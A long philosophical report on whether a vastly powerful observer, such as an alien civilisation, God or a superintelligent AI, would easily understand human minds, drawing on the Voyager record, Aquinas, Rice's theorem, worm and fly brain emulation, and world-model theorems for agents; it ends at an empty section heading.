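# Does Great Power Make Other Minds Easy to Understand?

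## The claim and the kinds of understanding it runs together

People often assume that an enormously capable being would find it easy to understand creatures very unlike itself. The being might be an advanced extraterrestrial civilisation, a god, or a superintelligent AI, one whose abilities far exceed those of any human. In this report, the being is called the observer, and the creature it tries to understand, usually a human, is called the subject.

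The assumption is usually a step towards some other conclusion, and its form varies by field. One of those fields is SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 1977 NASA launched the two Voyager probes, each carrying a gold-coated record of music, pictures and sounds from Earth for anyone who might find it. Ann Druyan, who helped to choose the contents, suggested adding an EEG, a recording of the electrical activity of a human brain. *Voyager, the love story* (2011) quotes the question behind her idea: could a highly advanced technology, several million years from now, decipher human thoughts from such a trace? The team liked the idea and recorded Druyan's own brain. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who led the project, made a similar but smaller assumption. He accepted some loss of sound quality because the finders would be "as clever as they would have to be to acquire the record".

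Christian theology has a much older version of the claim. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that God knows everything creatures think and want. Pasnau's *On God's Knowledge* reproduces a passage where Aquinas cites a psalm in which the maker of human hearts also understands all their works. In *That God knows the Motions of the Will*, a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argued that God causes minds and their acts, and so knows their thoughts by knowing himself.

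In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses the assumption to argue against the fear that a superintelligent AI with the goal of making people happy might pursue it literally and disastrously, say by rewiring their brains. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to work out how to rewire a brain, yet stupid enough to wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

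### Three readings of the claim

Aquinas, Druyan and Pinker do not all make the same claim. The boldest reading, which this report calls the built-in reading, is that power includes understanding of others, so a being without the understanding would not have the power. Aquinas argued for it in *Of God's Knowledge*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, roughly as follows. God understands himself perfectly. Knowing a thing perfectly requires knowing its power perfectly, which in turn requires knowing what that power extends to. God's power, as the first cause, extends to everything else, so God must know everything else.

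The argument depends heavily on its opening premise, which requires an observer that knows itself perfectly and whose power created the subject. A spacefaring civilisation that had just discovered Earth would meet neither condition. Pinker reaches the built-in reading without relying on creation. He holds that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could not build intelligence without it.

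A more modest reading, the attainable one, is that power is enough to gain the understanding if the observer tries, even starting from complete ignorance. Druyan's question belongs here, since her imagined finders would have to work hard on the recording. So does a proposal by Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, who suggests in *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?* that we transmit the entire World Wide Web, because clever beings would then have enough data to decipher it. He compares this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which he thinks someone would have deciphered even without the Rosetta Stone because there are so many of them. Designers of shorter messages rely on common ground instead of volume. In *Earth Calling the Cosmos*, Shostak writes that the designers of these pictograms assume the aliens have studied mathematics, physics, astronomy and biology.

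The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* distinguishes occurrent knowledge, which the knower has in mind, from dispositional knowledge, which the knower has without thinking of it at that moment. Either kind would satisfy the built-in reading. An observer that could find something out but has not yet done so has neither kind, and so satisfies only the attainable reading.

On the third reading, which the word "easy" suggests, gaining the understanding takes little data, time or computation. Shostak's proposal gives this reading little support. By his estimate, the Web would take up to half a year to send by microwave, or two days by infrared laser, and he is confident that anyone could read it because there is so much material. Pinker openly rejects the idea. Understanding, he writes, "does not obey Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that computer chips keep doubling in capacity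 every couple of years. He argues that knowledge comes from forming explanations and testing them against the world, one domain at a time, and that events in the world unfold at their own pace.

That is in tension with his argument about blunders. If an intelligent system has to learn one domain at a time, it might learn neurosurgery before it learns what people mean by "happy", and the combination he calls self-refuting would be possible, at least for a while. His case would then depend more on his other argument, that nobody would hand control of the world to a machine without testing it.

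How easy a calculation is also depends on the observer's resources. A calculation that would occupy every computer on Earth might be trivial for an observer with a computer the size of a moon. Data are harder to get than computing power, because some evidence has vanished and some does not exist until the subject does something.

Different evidence would count against each of the three readings. A single powerful observer that misunderstood its subject would refute the built-in reading, at least for beings of that kind. The attainable reading could still be true in that case, because the observer might not have tried to understand. A fact about the subject that the observer couldn't settle, however long and hard it looked, would count against the attainable reading. The low-effort reading could be false merely because understanding took a lot of effort.

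### Power and intelligence

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes in the world. An agent can bring about infinitely many states of affairs and still plainly not be all-powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives the example of an agent that can move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but cannot move a heavy boulder. Unlimited force is not enough either, since an agent might produce infinite energy and be unable to direct it. The entry adds that power requires opportunity as well as ability. An observer with a perfect brain scanner on the far side of the galaxy has the ability to read a brain on Earth, but not the opportunity.

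That definition does not include knowledge, so philosophers of religion treat omnipotence and omniscience as two attributes. On the standard definition, a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa even allows that the two attributes could conflict, so that a perfect being might not know every truth if knowing them all would leave it with less power or benevolence.

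Intelligence is a different ability again. Pinker defines it as the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky settled for the ability to solve hard problems. These are close enough to combine into one definition, the ability to find means to one's goals, including in problems one has not met before. A thing can have large effects without intelligence. Minsky (1985) pointed out in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that coral animals build on a larger scale than the Pyramids, yet nobody credits them with solving a problem. A thing can also be intelligent without having large effects. Pinker describes a superintelligent system that gets no human cooperation as an impotent brain in a vat.

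Most powerful beings that people worry or dream about have both power and intelligence, but their power need not come from their own intelligence. A pilot can cross an ocean in an aircraft that she could never have designed. Similarly, a civilisation might cross interstellar space in machines whose makers died out long before, and its arrival at the Voyager record would show only that somebody had once been intelligent enough to build them. Even the makers might be poor at understanding other minds. Pinker himself calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge for a particular kind of problem, and a species with superb gadgets for propulsion might have poor ones for understanding strangers. Anyone who argues from power to understanding therefore has to justify two inferences, first from power to intelligence and then from general intelligence to a grasp of other minds.

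### Five kinds of understanding

"Understanding" is the looser of the two words in the claim. Imagine a visitor from another star, powerful enough to rearrange the solar system, that spends an afternoon watching one woman. She has eaten nothing since before dawn and is hungry. There is bread in front of her and nobody is stopping her from taking it, but she waits until sunset to eat. She is keeping a religious fast, which the visitor does not know. The visitor might find out at least five things about her.

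The most basic kind of understanding is recognising that she has a mind. A visitor that failed to do so might class her with the flowers that open at dusk, as a living thing that responds to light. Recognising that she perceives and decides would be a real discovery, but by itself it wouldn't tell the visitor what she is doing. In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent beings*, the philosophers Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) list two separate assumptions that people often make about extraterrestrials: that they would recognise humans and that they would understand them.

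Prediction means saying correctly what the subject will do, by whatever method. After a week of watching, the visitor could write down the rule that she eats when the sun is below the horizon. The rule would work on most days, and the visitor could use it without suspecting that she has a mind. It would fail on a day when she was ill, if her religion excuses the sick from fasting. A visitor able to model her whole body, cell by cell, might predict that day correctly too, but its model would still contain no statement about religion.

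A visitor that watches for a week also sees only seven sunsets, even if it thinks a million times faster than a human. To get more evidence in that time, it would need another source.

Interpretation means saying what the subject believes, wants and means. Here the visitor would learn that she believes God asks this of her, and that she wants the bread but wants to keep the fast more. It would learn that when a neighbour offers her a plate and she answers "No, I'm fine", she means that she will not eat yet, and is not denying that she is hungry. The visitor could get all this right and still might not be able to say whether she will give in at four o'clock. On one view of free will, nobody could. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that even an omniscient God does not foreknow free actions, though such a God would know what she believes about fasting.

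Decoding a signal is also different from interpreting it. In Atlas Obscura's *Aliens Might Never Appreciate How Cool Voyager's Golden Record Is*, the linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen imagines finders who play the Voyager record's sounds while flipping through its images, as if the two made a slideshow. At one point, the sound of a chainsaw accompanies a picture of a daffodil. The finders have recovered the sounds and pictures but drawn a false connection between them. A visitor might likewise translate every word the woman says at dusk and wrongly conclude that she worships the sunset.

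To know what she values, the visitor would have to know what she cares about, in what order, and what she would give up for it, including in choices she has never faced. This overlaps with interpretation, because both deal with what she wants, but it covers more. Suppose the visitor feels sorry for her and can darken the sky over her town at three in the afternoon. Knowing that she wants to wait for sunset does little to show whether she would then eat. Two different motives would produce exactly the same behavior on every ordinary day but could lead to different choices here. If she cares about obeying God, the artificial dusk is a trick, and she will go on waiting for the real one. If she mainly cares about sharing a meal with her family when the whole street sits down to eat, she may join them.

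The last kind is experiential knowledge, which is knowing what it is like to be in the subject's conscious states. For the woman, that might include her late-afternoon headache and how the last fifteen minutes before sunset feel. A visitor that lives on starlight might predict every mouthful and interpret every word without ever having been hungry. Another visitor, from a species that often starves, might know hunger well yet wrongly assume that she hasn't noticed the bread.

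Philosophers dispute whether knowing every fact would give even a god this kind of understanding. Linda Zagzebski has proposed an attribute she calls omnisubjectivity, a perfect grasp of the first-person perspective of every conscious being. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on omniscience observes that such a grasp does not seem to be knowledge of propositions, but Zagzebski maintains that omniscience entails it.

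Druyan's contribution to the Voyager record shows how easily these kinds of understanding are confused. In *Dear Voyagers*, Druyan (2019) recalls meditating blindfolded for an hour while instruments recorded signals from her brain and heart. She had scripted her thoughts to cover ideas and historical figures whose memory she hoped to preserve. But two days earlier she and Sagan had decided to get married, and she believes the record also captured her feeling of being newly in love. The team compressed the hour into one minute of sound, which resembles a string of exploding firecrackers. A finder might work out only that the source was a living brain. It might recover the script but miss the joy, or detect strong emotion without knowing that it concerned Sagan. Yet according to *Voyager, the love story*, she is the only one on the record whom the aliens might have a chance to "truly get to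 know".

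## Recognition: whether a greater mind contains a lesser one

A finder who worked out that Druyan's recording came from a living brain would have achieved recognition, the most basic kind of understanding. People often expect an advanced being to manage this and much more because they assume that a higher intelligence includes the lower ones. Szocik and Abylkasymova set out this containment argument in numbered steps in order to reject it.

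### The containment argument

They start by accepting an argument that visitors from beyond the region we can monitor must be more intelligent than we are. The argument is that intelligent beings build advanced vehicles, and the most advanced that humans have built fly in orbit or to the Moon. Travel between planets or stars takes a more advanced intelligence than humans have today, and the visitors must have built craft for such travel. The claim about interstellar craft is doubtful, since both Voyager probes have entered interstellar space, and carrying passengers might mostly take more time and money rather than greater intelligence. But suppose the visitors are cleverer than us.

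The containment argument is that the visitors must be able to understand us because their more developed intelligence contains human intelligence, perhaps as an earlier stage of its own development. This follows only if intelligence develops along a single line, so that anyone ahead of us was once at our stage, if a mind keeps its earlier stages as it develops, and if keeping a stage enables it to understand other creatures at that stage.

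Szocik and Abylkasymova mostly attack the idea that intelligence develops along a single line. They cite the biologist Ernst Mayr, who saw intelligence as a rare adaptation to particular circumstances rather than the endpoint of evolution. They also draw on a view from nineteenth-century German philosophers that humans are born without weapons or armour and that intelligence makes up for the lack. A species that solved the same problems in other ways might have a different sort of intelligence, for different purposes, and might see nothing intelligent in what we do. The argument from defencelessness is speculative. They concede that there are strong arguments on the other side, because physical laws may lead all intelligences to solve problems in similar ways. Still, two species could do so without either having been an earlier version of the other.

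Human cases weaken the rest of the argument. Every adult was once a baby, but nobody can remember what a newborn sees, so psychologists have to run experiments to find out. Our ancestors included fish, and our brains still share a basic layout with fish brains, but this doesn't tell us what a trout is trying to do. Visitors from another star would not even share ancestry with us.

Szocik and Abylkasymova propose, in place of the containment argument, that an advanced being may be unable to understand human intelligence or even recognise it. They say such a being would not see signs of intelligence in our machines, our radio signals, or the numbers and equations that people assume to be universal. They contrast this with the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens have singled us out as special and watch us as people watch animals in a zoo. The beings in their scenario would know that we are alive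 but would not tell us apart from the other animals.

The inference from the makers to their products is too quick. People recognise a spider's web as something an animal built without thinking the spider clever, and a visitor might see a radio telescope the same way. The paper's title states that extraterrestrial intelligence is unable to recognise humans, but its premises show only that being more advanced doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. That is enough to defeat the containment argument, which requires such a guarantee.

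### Fish

The two philosophers illustrate their case with fish, which might be as intelligent as we are on some scale that humans have never devised. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a human brain can support some abilities that people treat as essential to intelligence and a fish's brain cannot. A visitor would therefore have better grounds for rating us highly than we have for rating fish highly. The philosophers answer by supposing that our brains look to the visitor the way fish brains look to us.

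A visitor that reserved the word "intelligent" for minds far beyond ours would be using a higher standard than we do, and by that standard it would be right to leave us out, much as a grandmaster is right not to call a beginner a strong player. Recognising a mind only requires noticing that a creature perceives and decides. Most people can do this with fish, and even those who think fish are stupid know that fish see, look for food and flee.

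Another reply is that the example shows a lack of interest, not a lack of ability. Most people don't know what fish can do because they have never looked. Szocik and Abylkasymova invite this reply, since they describe the visitor as not applying the criterion of intelligence to life on Earth at all. The example therefore doesn't show that the visitor would be unable to recognize intelligence here if it looked.

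The reply seems right as far as it goes. It gives up the claim that power already includes understanding and keeps the claim that power makes understanding attainable. The fish example contains no observer that had a stake in the answer and still missed it. But people usually take an interest in something because they already suspect there is something to find. A visitor that has classed humans with lichen has no reason to carry out the study that would change its mind, so its lack of interest could last indefinitely. (Szocik and Abylkasymova expect such a visitor to be morally indifferent to us, which is a separate matter.)

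### Running a lesser mind as a program

The containment argument is stronger when it doesn't depend on ancestry. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any program, given a description of the program and enough time and memory. General-purpose computers are finite versions of this machine, so any of them can run what any other can, though perhaps very slowly. If some program could reproduce the workings of a human brain closely enough, an observer with a large enough computer could run a human mind on it.

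Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that anyone who thinks minds are physical must accept that accurate software simulations of them are possible, and that a powerful mind could generate a lesser one inside itself as an idea. His argument also requires the physics of the brain to be computable. He adds that a human mind can never fully understand a mind with vastly more states, because it has too few states of its own to represent them all. Conversely, a larger mind has enough states to represent a smaller one, but this doesn't guarantee that it can understand the smaller mind.

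The argument from universal computation also proves too much. A clerk with unlimited paper could run a superintelligence's program by hand, one instruction at a time, over billions of years. He would know only the step he was carrying out, such as adding two numbers. But if running a mind's program were enough to understand it, he would understand the superintelligence, and understanding would not depend on power.

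The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection famous in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering one set of Chinese characters with another. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Philosophers still argue about this, but the reply doesn't help the observer. If the visitor from another star runs a copy of the fasting woman, the copy may understand the fast, but running it gives the visitor no more understanding than the man in the room has of Chinese.

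The copy would still be very useful. The visitor could darken the copy's sky at three in the afternoon, see whether she eats, then reset her and try again with the family out of the room. The visitor could also stop the program at any moment and read the state of every neuron. These methods would be excellent for predicting what she does and might also help in interpreting it, but the visitor would have to design the experiments and make sense of the results. People also disagree about whether running the copy would reveal what her hunger feels like.

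Artificial neural networks raise the same difficulty. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy points out that a complete and exact account of how a network reached a decision would just be a copy of the network, which explains nothing because an explanation has to be simpler than the thing it explains. He imagines a lender whose network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions the top two is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 counted too. He thinks the problem remains when another AI asks for the explanation.

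He uses a counting argument to show that nobody can always escape the problem. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. This is correct, but the strings that can't be shortened are the ones without a pattern. Living creatures are full of patterns. In the woman's case, one sentence about the sun described most of her week.

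### Rice's theorem

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out one version of how the observer might skip the experiments and test the program directly for whatever it wants to know, such as whether the program is a mind. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and on which inputs it runs forever. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether that program has it. In symbols, let φₑ be the partial function that program e computes, and let C be a set of computable partial functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then no algorithm decides, for every e, whether φₑ belongs to C.

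The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program has a certain property, and that a program which never outputs anything lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has the property. Given a program M and an input x, we can write a new program that takes any input y, runs M on x, and then, if M finishes, runs G on y. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as G and so has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. The algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, which contradicts Turing's result.

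Yampolskiy's 2014 paper applies Rice's theorem to minds. He imagines listing every possible mind by going through the whole numbers, treating each as a program and checking whether it encodes a mind. He takes the theorem to rule out this check, but his summary, that it forbids determining non-trivial properties of random programs, is too loose. The theorem shows only that no single method can give the right answer for every program. Methods that sometimes answer "don't know" are still possible, and programmers regularly prove things about particular programs. The theorem also covers only what a program computes, so it doesn't directly apply if being a mind depends on how the program works inside, as many philosophers think.

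The limit mostly disappears for a single finite creature. An observer can learn what the creature's program does with a given input in the next hour by running it for an hour's worth of steps. Yampolskiy himself suggests a time limit as a way around the theorem. Even questions about the indefinite future can be answered in principle, because a deterministic machine with finitely many states and no further input must eventually repeat a state and then loop. But the number of states can make this impractical. Three hundred neurons that could each only be on or off would have 2^300 joint states, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

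### Worms and flies

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. It was the first animal to have its nervous system mapped. John White and colleagues published the map in 1986, after a project of about 15 years in which they traced neurons by hand through printed electron micrographs. It shows some 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes chemical signals to another. The gap between humans and this worm is roughly the gap between the imagined observer and us. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that ordinary consumer hardware has enough memory and speed to simulate the worm's nervous system.

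They distinguish between such a program being a simulation and being an emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them by reproducing the causes inside the original. A language model trained on somebody's diary simulates the writer. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

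Nobody has emulated the worm. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on the problem at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if it was still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes the problem as still open in 2025, after more than 25 years of attempts.

The longest-running attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011. Its February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a simulation in which 302 identical model neurons drive 95 muscles in a soft body, and runs of 15 milliseconds produce movement. According to the project, the simulated worm's speed and body curvature are within 15 per cent of a real worm's, but the software for checking this automatically does not work. Signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so a tap on the simulated worm has no effect on its nervous system.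 The roadmap scheduled a response to touch for December 2026.

A 2024 model called BAAIWorm does have feedback from body to brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model, which uses 136 neurons simulated in detail, zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. The map does not show the properties of the synapses, so the model's builders tuned those properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

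The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and researchers can't measure living activity in the dead slices that an electron microscope needs. The older method of attaching electrodes to neurons works on about three at a time, according to Asterisk. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light, measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often flowed differently from what the anatomy predicted. Two worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out that the existing molecular, wiring and activity data come from different worms. A model that combined them all would therefore not be a copy of any individual worm.

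Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Fruit flies have some 500 times as many neurons as the worm, and simulations of them have had far more publicity. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the novel part, the link between brain and body. Two weeks later a team under the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted a preprint on a project it had begun in December. The team had attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a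 simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked, so walking is poor evidence that a fly's brain controls the body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceding that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

Hobbyists had flies playing video games by September. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The title refers to a fly that plays a rhythm game. Its creator said the fly had overtrained on one track and could not handle others.

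A more careful test runs the wiring as mapped, without fitting anything to behaviour. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with 172,433 neurons from a female fly. They chose 15 pathways whose roles in real flies biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as a pass. Seven passed, including one in which sugar sensors activated the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis and bitter sensors suppressed it. One escape pathway failed until the researchers added by hand an electrical connection missing from the map. When the model controlled a simulated body, it reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 per cent when the wiring was shuffled.

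Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and traced the fly's success at finding food to a rule written by Minnick and colleagues, rather than to the fly's wiring. The rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, and the network contributed to the steering only through a single number that scaled the rule up or down. Without the rule, the rebuilt fly reached 1.9 sources on average, the same as a random walk. With the number fixed, it reached 23.5 sources with its real wiring and 22.9 with shuffled wiring, so shuffling had hurt performance by shrinking that number. The rebuild was inexact, and its intact fly normally reached about 23 sources where the original reached about 30. But if the wiring had been doing the navigating, shuffling it should have mattered even with the number fixed.

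Muñoz Arias also tested how much the wiring of two flies, one female and one male, could do in a simulated body without such help. Both flies extended the proboscis when sugar touched their mouthparts and resisted when something pushed on a leg joint. The resistance reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the artificial muscles and motors. Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. Sugar under the feet had no effect, although real flies respond to it. When Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers for walking and flying, the wiring could steer them.

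These failures are those of human researchers with human instruments, and a more powerful observer might measure everything the maps leave out. But they count against the idea that a big enough computer makes copying a mind easy, since a lack of computing power isn't what has held up work on the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. An observer could avoid that question by copying every molecule, but it would then have far more to measure, and it would still have to study the copy. The builders of the food-finding fly could read every variable in their program, but it took another researcher's experiments to find out which part was steering the fly.

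## Control: what an agent must know about the things it affects

An observer might come to understand a subject by copying its brain, but there is also an argument that any observer with power over people must already know a good deal about them. To bring about an outcome on purpose, an agent has to choose actions that lead to it, which seems to require some idea of what each action will do. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have formalized this idea in theorems, which give the built-in reading its strongest formal support.

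### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early version comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant. The hunter succeeds if he hits the bird despite changes in its angle, the wind and the light. The paper's theorem measures success by how little the outcomes vary, using entropy, which is low when one outcome is far more probable than the rest.

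The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event with the same action. To prove it, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with different actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator is not one of the best. If a regulator is one of the best, all its possible responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can delete all but one of them without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

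This is a much weaker claim than the one in their title. They admit that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though these are needlessly complex. The rule may also assign the same action to every event, a worse problem, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. By this definition, a paperweight is a model of the wind, even though it keeps papers on a desk by doing the same thing in every breeze.

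*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that does cover every good regulator. Whenever a system keeps something within an acceptable range, such as a room's temperature between 19 and 25 °C, an outsider can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as signals come in. But the beliefs may be trivial. An outsider could interpret the paperweight, for example, as having a single unchanging belief, that the wind is no stronger than it can withstand. A different outsider might also attribute different beliefs to the same system.

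The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot crossing a room doesn't need a stored map if it can look for the table each time it moves. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from such loops of perception and action. Virgo and colleagues note that artificial life researchers have since built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

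Conant and Ashby thought control by correction was second best, because it starts only after something has gone wrong. A cow's body generates more heat if its blood cools, but normally its skin detects cold air first and its body responds before the blood temperature drops. An observer could also control people by correction, pushing them back whenever they strayed from a path, without knowing why they strayed. This would work as long as the observer could see the mistakes and reverse them.

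### How choices reveal a world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether a generally capable agent could do without a world model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of moving to each next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limit on its error. Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else.

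The agent's goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the depth n is the number of goals in the longest sequence. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault, so it must judge which is more likely to work.

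An agent with failure rate d must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − d) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with d = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem is that the agent's policy, the full rule for what it does in each situation for each goal, contains enough information to estimate every P. The proof uses either-or choices. Suppose the robot has a sticky valve that opens on a fraction P of attempts. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then try the valve 25 times, succeeding if the valve opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and then make the same 25 attempts, succeeding if the valve opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the valve opens, so it can only bet on the more likely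 outcome, and the button it presses first shows which outcome it chose.

We then repeat the question with different values of k. If the valve opens about half the time, it will almost certainly open at least once in 25 attempts, so a perfect robot presses red when k is 0. When k is 25, green is certain to win. In between, a perfect robot switches from red to green at the median number of openings. If it switches at 12 or 13, P must be about a half. We can work out P without letting the robot touch the valve, because we only need to know which button it would press.

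Each attempt involves two goals, returning to the valve and getting the specified result, and the button adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. An imperfect robot may bet wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, which moves the switch a little. But it can't bet against heavy odds without exceeding its failure rate. Richens and colleagues derive this limit on the error:

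|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a perfect agent at depth 51 and a valve that opens half the time, the right-hand side is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the estimate must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Great depth can make up for poor reliability, so an agent that did only 1 per cent as well as the best possible one would still have to know P to within 0.1 if it did so on goals of depth 5,001.

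The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If the valve opens once in a hundred attempts, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. The agent could believe that the valve never opens and still pass the test. The perfect agent presses green from the start because there is a 78 per cent chance of no openings in 25 attempts. It would make the same choices for any P up to about 2.7 per cent. An observer might likewise manage a population successfully for years without learning what makes it revolt.

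Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. With tests of depth 50, the estimates were off by an average of 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience, and 0.034 for agents with 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but encouragingly, the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had designed these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether agents designed without a model end up with one.

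Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This conflicts with Brooks's view less than it seems to, because they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows the probabilities in any deeper sense. The information might exist only in how the agent would respond to thousands of different goals, and a robot with no stored map could meet that condition. The test also removes the feedback that Brooks relied on, because the robot has to press a button before it has tried the valve. A robot that could experiment first might do well even if it started with no knowledge, although it would then be learning P.

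More importantly, the theorem shows that a capable agent must have knowledge of its domain, but not that this knowledge is easy to get. Richens and colleagues infer that nobody can guarantee that an agent will be generally capable in a domain that is too complex or unpredictable to model. If human minds are that hard to model, an observer could have immense power over matter and much less over people.

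### Immediate goals and hidden states

The theorem also depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals must all come true in the next state can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about any P. It only needs to know which action is best for each goal. A guard may know that shouting clears a room more reliably than asking, without knowing whether shouting works 60 or 99 per cent of the time. In the extreme case where every action has the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the paperweight problem: repeating one action can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

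The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything, whereas people's thoughts are mostly hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and allowed agents to act partly at random, as long as d is below one half. If d could be one half or more, an agent could toss a coin between the two buttons and always do at least half as well as the best agent, while its choices revealed nothing.

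Cifuentes's result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. The goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button a blind robot can move at random and will eventually have tried the valve 25 times. The only skill it needs is in its first bet, the choice of button. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result also doesn't carry over to goals that concern only what the agent observes, since an agent can be perfect at those without knowing the hidden world. For example, an agent whose goal is to see people kneel when it passes may never need to find out which of them are loyal.

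Nayebi's version deals with observations directly and requires the agent to do well only on average. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose the visitor from another star sees the fasting woman at noon on two days, with bread in front of her each time. She is well on one day, with a 90 per cent chance of refusing the bread, and ill on the other, with a 90 per cent chance of eating it. Because the two scenes look the same, a visitor with no memory of the morning has to treat them alike, and will win half its bets on average when it could have won 90 per cent. To bet well, it must remember something that distinguishes the two days.

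This theorem comes closer than the others to requiring a grasp of the subject's hidden condition. But the visitor might remember only that she coughed at breakfast, and have no idea what illness is or why it excuses her from fasting. The visitor doesn't need to know the probabilities either, since it would bet the same way at 60 per cent as at 90. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

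### What the model can leave out

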